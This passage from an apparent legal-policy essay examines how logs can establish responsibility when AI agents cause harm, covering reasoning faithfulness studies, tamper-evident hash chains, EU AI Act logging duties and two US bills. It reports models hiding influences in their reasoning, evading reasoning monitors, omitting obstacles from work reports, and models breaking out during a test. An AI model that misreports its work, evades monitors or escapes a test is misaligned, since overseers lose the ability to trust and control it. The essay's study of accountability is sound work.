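The stated reason at 09:14 is probably the least reliable part of the log, even though it looks like the most useful. A model's written reasoning is more output from the same model, and it may leave out whatever influenced the choice.

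In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions, first plainly and then with a hint pointing to one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very likely caused the switch, so a faithful explanation would have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. When the hint was a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer, the rates were 41 per cent for Claude and 19 per cent for R1. Unfaithful explanations also tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a court should not treat detail as a sign of honesty.

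Both models are old, but the problem persists in newer ones. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, reports that in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Emmons and colleagues (2025), however, found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that written reasoning is more informative when a task is too hard for the model to do without it. Planning a long break-in may be such a task, so the reasoning from OpenAI's Hugging Face incident is worth reading closely. Writing "clinically proven" takes no planning, so a model could produce the phrase for one reason and give another. The stated reason for the supplement claim should therefore count as a lead to follow up. A developer could, for example, rerun the same model a hundred times with and without the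 sales target and compare how often the claim appears.

Agents can also leave things out when they report on finished work. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI disclosed that in two of its tests the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The new models did about as well as the older one on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. Extra instructions in OpenAI's Codex substantially reduce the omissions.

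Suppose the seller tells the supplement agent to base its advertisement on a file of test results, and the file doesn't exist. The agent writes the advertisement anyway and reports that the campaign is finished. The seller wouldn't know that the advertisement's claim had no support. But the log would contain the failed attempt to open the file, provided that the program running the tools writes the log rather than the model.

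### When several companies hold the record

One company rarely has all the log entries. For the supplement campaign, the model's developer might have the reasoning, the company that built the agent might have the tool calls, and the email provider might have the delivery records. Their clocks may differ, and each company may delete its records on its own schedule. Matching the records is much easier if every company attaches the same reference number to the agent's run.

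Logs can also leave a gap when agents start other agents. Mukherjee and Chang note that by 2026 commercial programming tools could create teams of subordinate agents, some of which use tools without asking the user to confirm each action. A subordinate agent's log begins with an instruction from another agent, and unless the log identifies the source, the subordinate may seem to have obeyed a person. Mukherjee and Chang argue that several interacting agents can turn a gap in responsibility into an "accountability chasm". Part of this problem is missing records, which a developer can reduce by saving each handover between agents.

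Yao expects the evidence about MJ Rathbun to be similarly untidy, consisting of configuration files, scheduled tasks, blog drafts, the operator's prompts, records of switches between models and GitHub's own logs. Outside records are a useful check on logs kept by an interested party. The operator can edit their own files but not GitHub's record of when a comment appeared. In Heyneman's case, the Swiss businessman presumably still has the emails in which the agent agreed to the sponsorship.

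### Making changes detectable

The party that keeps the log is often the one the victim would sue. Yao treats this conflict of interest as a reason to require *tamper-evident* storage, which makes later changes detectable but doesn't necessarily prevent them.

A common method uses a *hash*, a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data. Changing even a comma in the data almost certainly produces a different code. The program calculates each entry's hash, *h*, from the entry itself, *e*, and the hash of the entry before it:

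*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

Here *H* is the calculation and *n* is the entry's position in the log. If the developer later removed the words "clinically proven" from the fourth entry, its hash would no longer match, and neither would the hashes of the fifth and sixth.

A company that controls the whole log could edit an entry and then recalculate the hashes to match. To guard against this, it can regularly send the latest hash to someone it doesn't control, such as an auditor. In practice the hash doesn't reveal the entries, so the auditor never has to see the seller's customer list.

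The method can't show that an entry was true or complete when the program wrote it, so a log that never captured the approval screen would still pass every check.

### When the log is missing

Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard includes a duty to keep forensic logs, which falls on whichever developer or deployer controls the logging. A missing or selectively kept log would count against that party. A court could draw an *adverse inference*, which means assuming the missing evidence would have hurt that party's case. It could also shift the burden of proof. For instance, if the supplement agent's developer had not kept the agent's standing instructions, the developer might have to prove that they did not encourage medical claims.

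US law already penalizes the loss of evidence, but only narrowly. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court may presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavorable to the party that lost it only if that party intended to deprive the other side of it. A party generally has no duty to preserve evidence until it can anticipate a lawsuit. The rule gives developers little reason to build activity logs, because a developer that never built one has not destroyed any evidence.

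Yao would close this gap by treating poor logging as evidence of a defective design. That goes too far if the missing log is itself the defect that makes the developer liable, because the customer fell ill from believing the email and would have done so even with a perfect log. The adverse inference is easier to defend because it resolves the uncertainty against the party that could most easily have avoided it, without treating the missing log as a cause of the illness.

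Privacy is the most serious objection. A full log of the supplement campaign contains 4,000 customers' addresses, and an agent that manages someone's inbox or bank account would record far more sensitive material. Many of the people in such a log never agreed to deal with an agent, and a large store of logs is an obvious target for thieves. Storage also costs money, especially if the log includes screenshots and whole web pages, and a small developer would find this harder to afford than Google would. Developers may also regard their standing instructions and safety rules as trade secrets.

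These objections are good reasons to limit what companies keep and who can read it, but they don't justify keeping nothing. A developer could save full details only for payments, outgoing messages and other steps that are hard to reverse, and delete them after a fixed period unless someone complains. Courts can restrict access to trade secrets during a case. A court should also consider who could have kept the log. If the seller turned logging off, the customer should be able to use the missing log against the seller but not against the developer.

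### European duties to keep and disclose records

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 12, these systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and deployer monitor the system in use.

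Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. A provider of hiring software might therefore record every applicant's score but not what the recruiter saw before rejecting someone.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI share a workflow. It proposes also recording when authority passes between person and system, when someone checks the work and who owns the final decision. This is a proposed reading of Article 12, whose text doesn't clearly require these records, but a court would need them to decide who chose a step.

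Providers must keep the logs for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* text gives deployers the same minimum. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, and other law, particularly on data protection, can change the period. datenschutz-notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* calls the six months a "legal baseline" for how long to keep data. Six months is short compared with the three years that the EU's new Product Liability Directive gives injured people to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible.

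None of these three duties applies yet. The European Union's July 2026 amendment postponed them, along with the rules on human oversight, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The same amendment lets the AI Office, the EU's AI regulator, order a company to retain any data the office needs to check compliance with the Act, and this power could matter sooner. It mainly covers systems whose model and application come from the same company, so it could reach ChatGPT Agent but probably not the agents HubSpot builds on OpenAI's models. An injured customer can't use it to obtain a log.

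The Product Liability Directive is more useful to the customer. Mondaq's *Radical Changes to Europe's Product Liability Rules Adopted* explains that a court can order disclosure once a claim is "plausible". The *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart* adds that disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, that the court must ensure confidentiality and that the defendant can also request evidence from the claimant. These safeguards partly answer the objection about trade secrets.

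The court can presume a defect if the company fails to comply, but Taylor Wessing's *Product liability directive* notes that nobody yet knows whether courts will do this for a minor technical breach or only when key information is missing. It is also unclear how they will treat a company that never kept a log. The directive requires disclosure of evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a developer could argue that it has disclosed everything it has. If courts accept that argument, companies will benefit from keeping poor records.

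### Two bills in the US Congress

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems. Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, lists preserving forensic records among the bill's aims, "so we actually learn from failures".

The bill would require a company to preserve its "model weights and telemetry" (the trained model and its operating data) only after the Department of Homeland Security had issued an emergency order. Anything the company had already deleted or never recorded would be unavailable. The bill doesn't define telemetry, so it might not include the approval screens or web pages that show who chose a step. The penalty for violating an order could reach $20 million a day.

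The department could issue such an order only after a serious incident, for example if a system acted in a way its developer did not intend and killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage. The supplement customer's illness would not qualify. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's critics could reply that the test ended when the models escaped, but the wording favors OpenAI. The bill's text is dated 13 July 2026, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, which may explain why it fits the case poorly.

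Victims would also struggle to get the records from the government, because under the bill, freedom of information laws would not apply to nonpublic information that companies submit. They could still ask a court to order the company to produce its own copy.

The second bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, deals with the more basic problem of finding out whose agent it was. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 9 September 2026. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Gottheimer's office, the bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to write standards for finding the agents on an organization's systems. Organizations would verify who built and who operates each agent, without relying only on the vendor's word. They would also monitor the agents and be able to revoke their access.

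Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* reports that the standards, which the agency would have a year to write, would also cover tamper-proof logs of agents' actions. A victim could use an agent's verified identity to find out whom to ask for the log, though the identity would not show who chose a harmful step. Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer, had no verified identity to work from and still knows the operator of MJ Rathbun only through an anonymous statement. The bill might not have helped him, because someone running an agent anonymously at home would have little reason to adopt its standards. They would bind federal agencies and pressure their contractors, but they would be voluntary for most other organizations.
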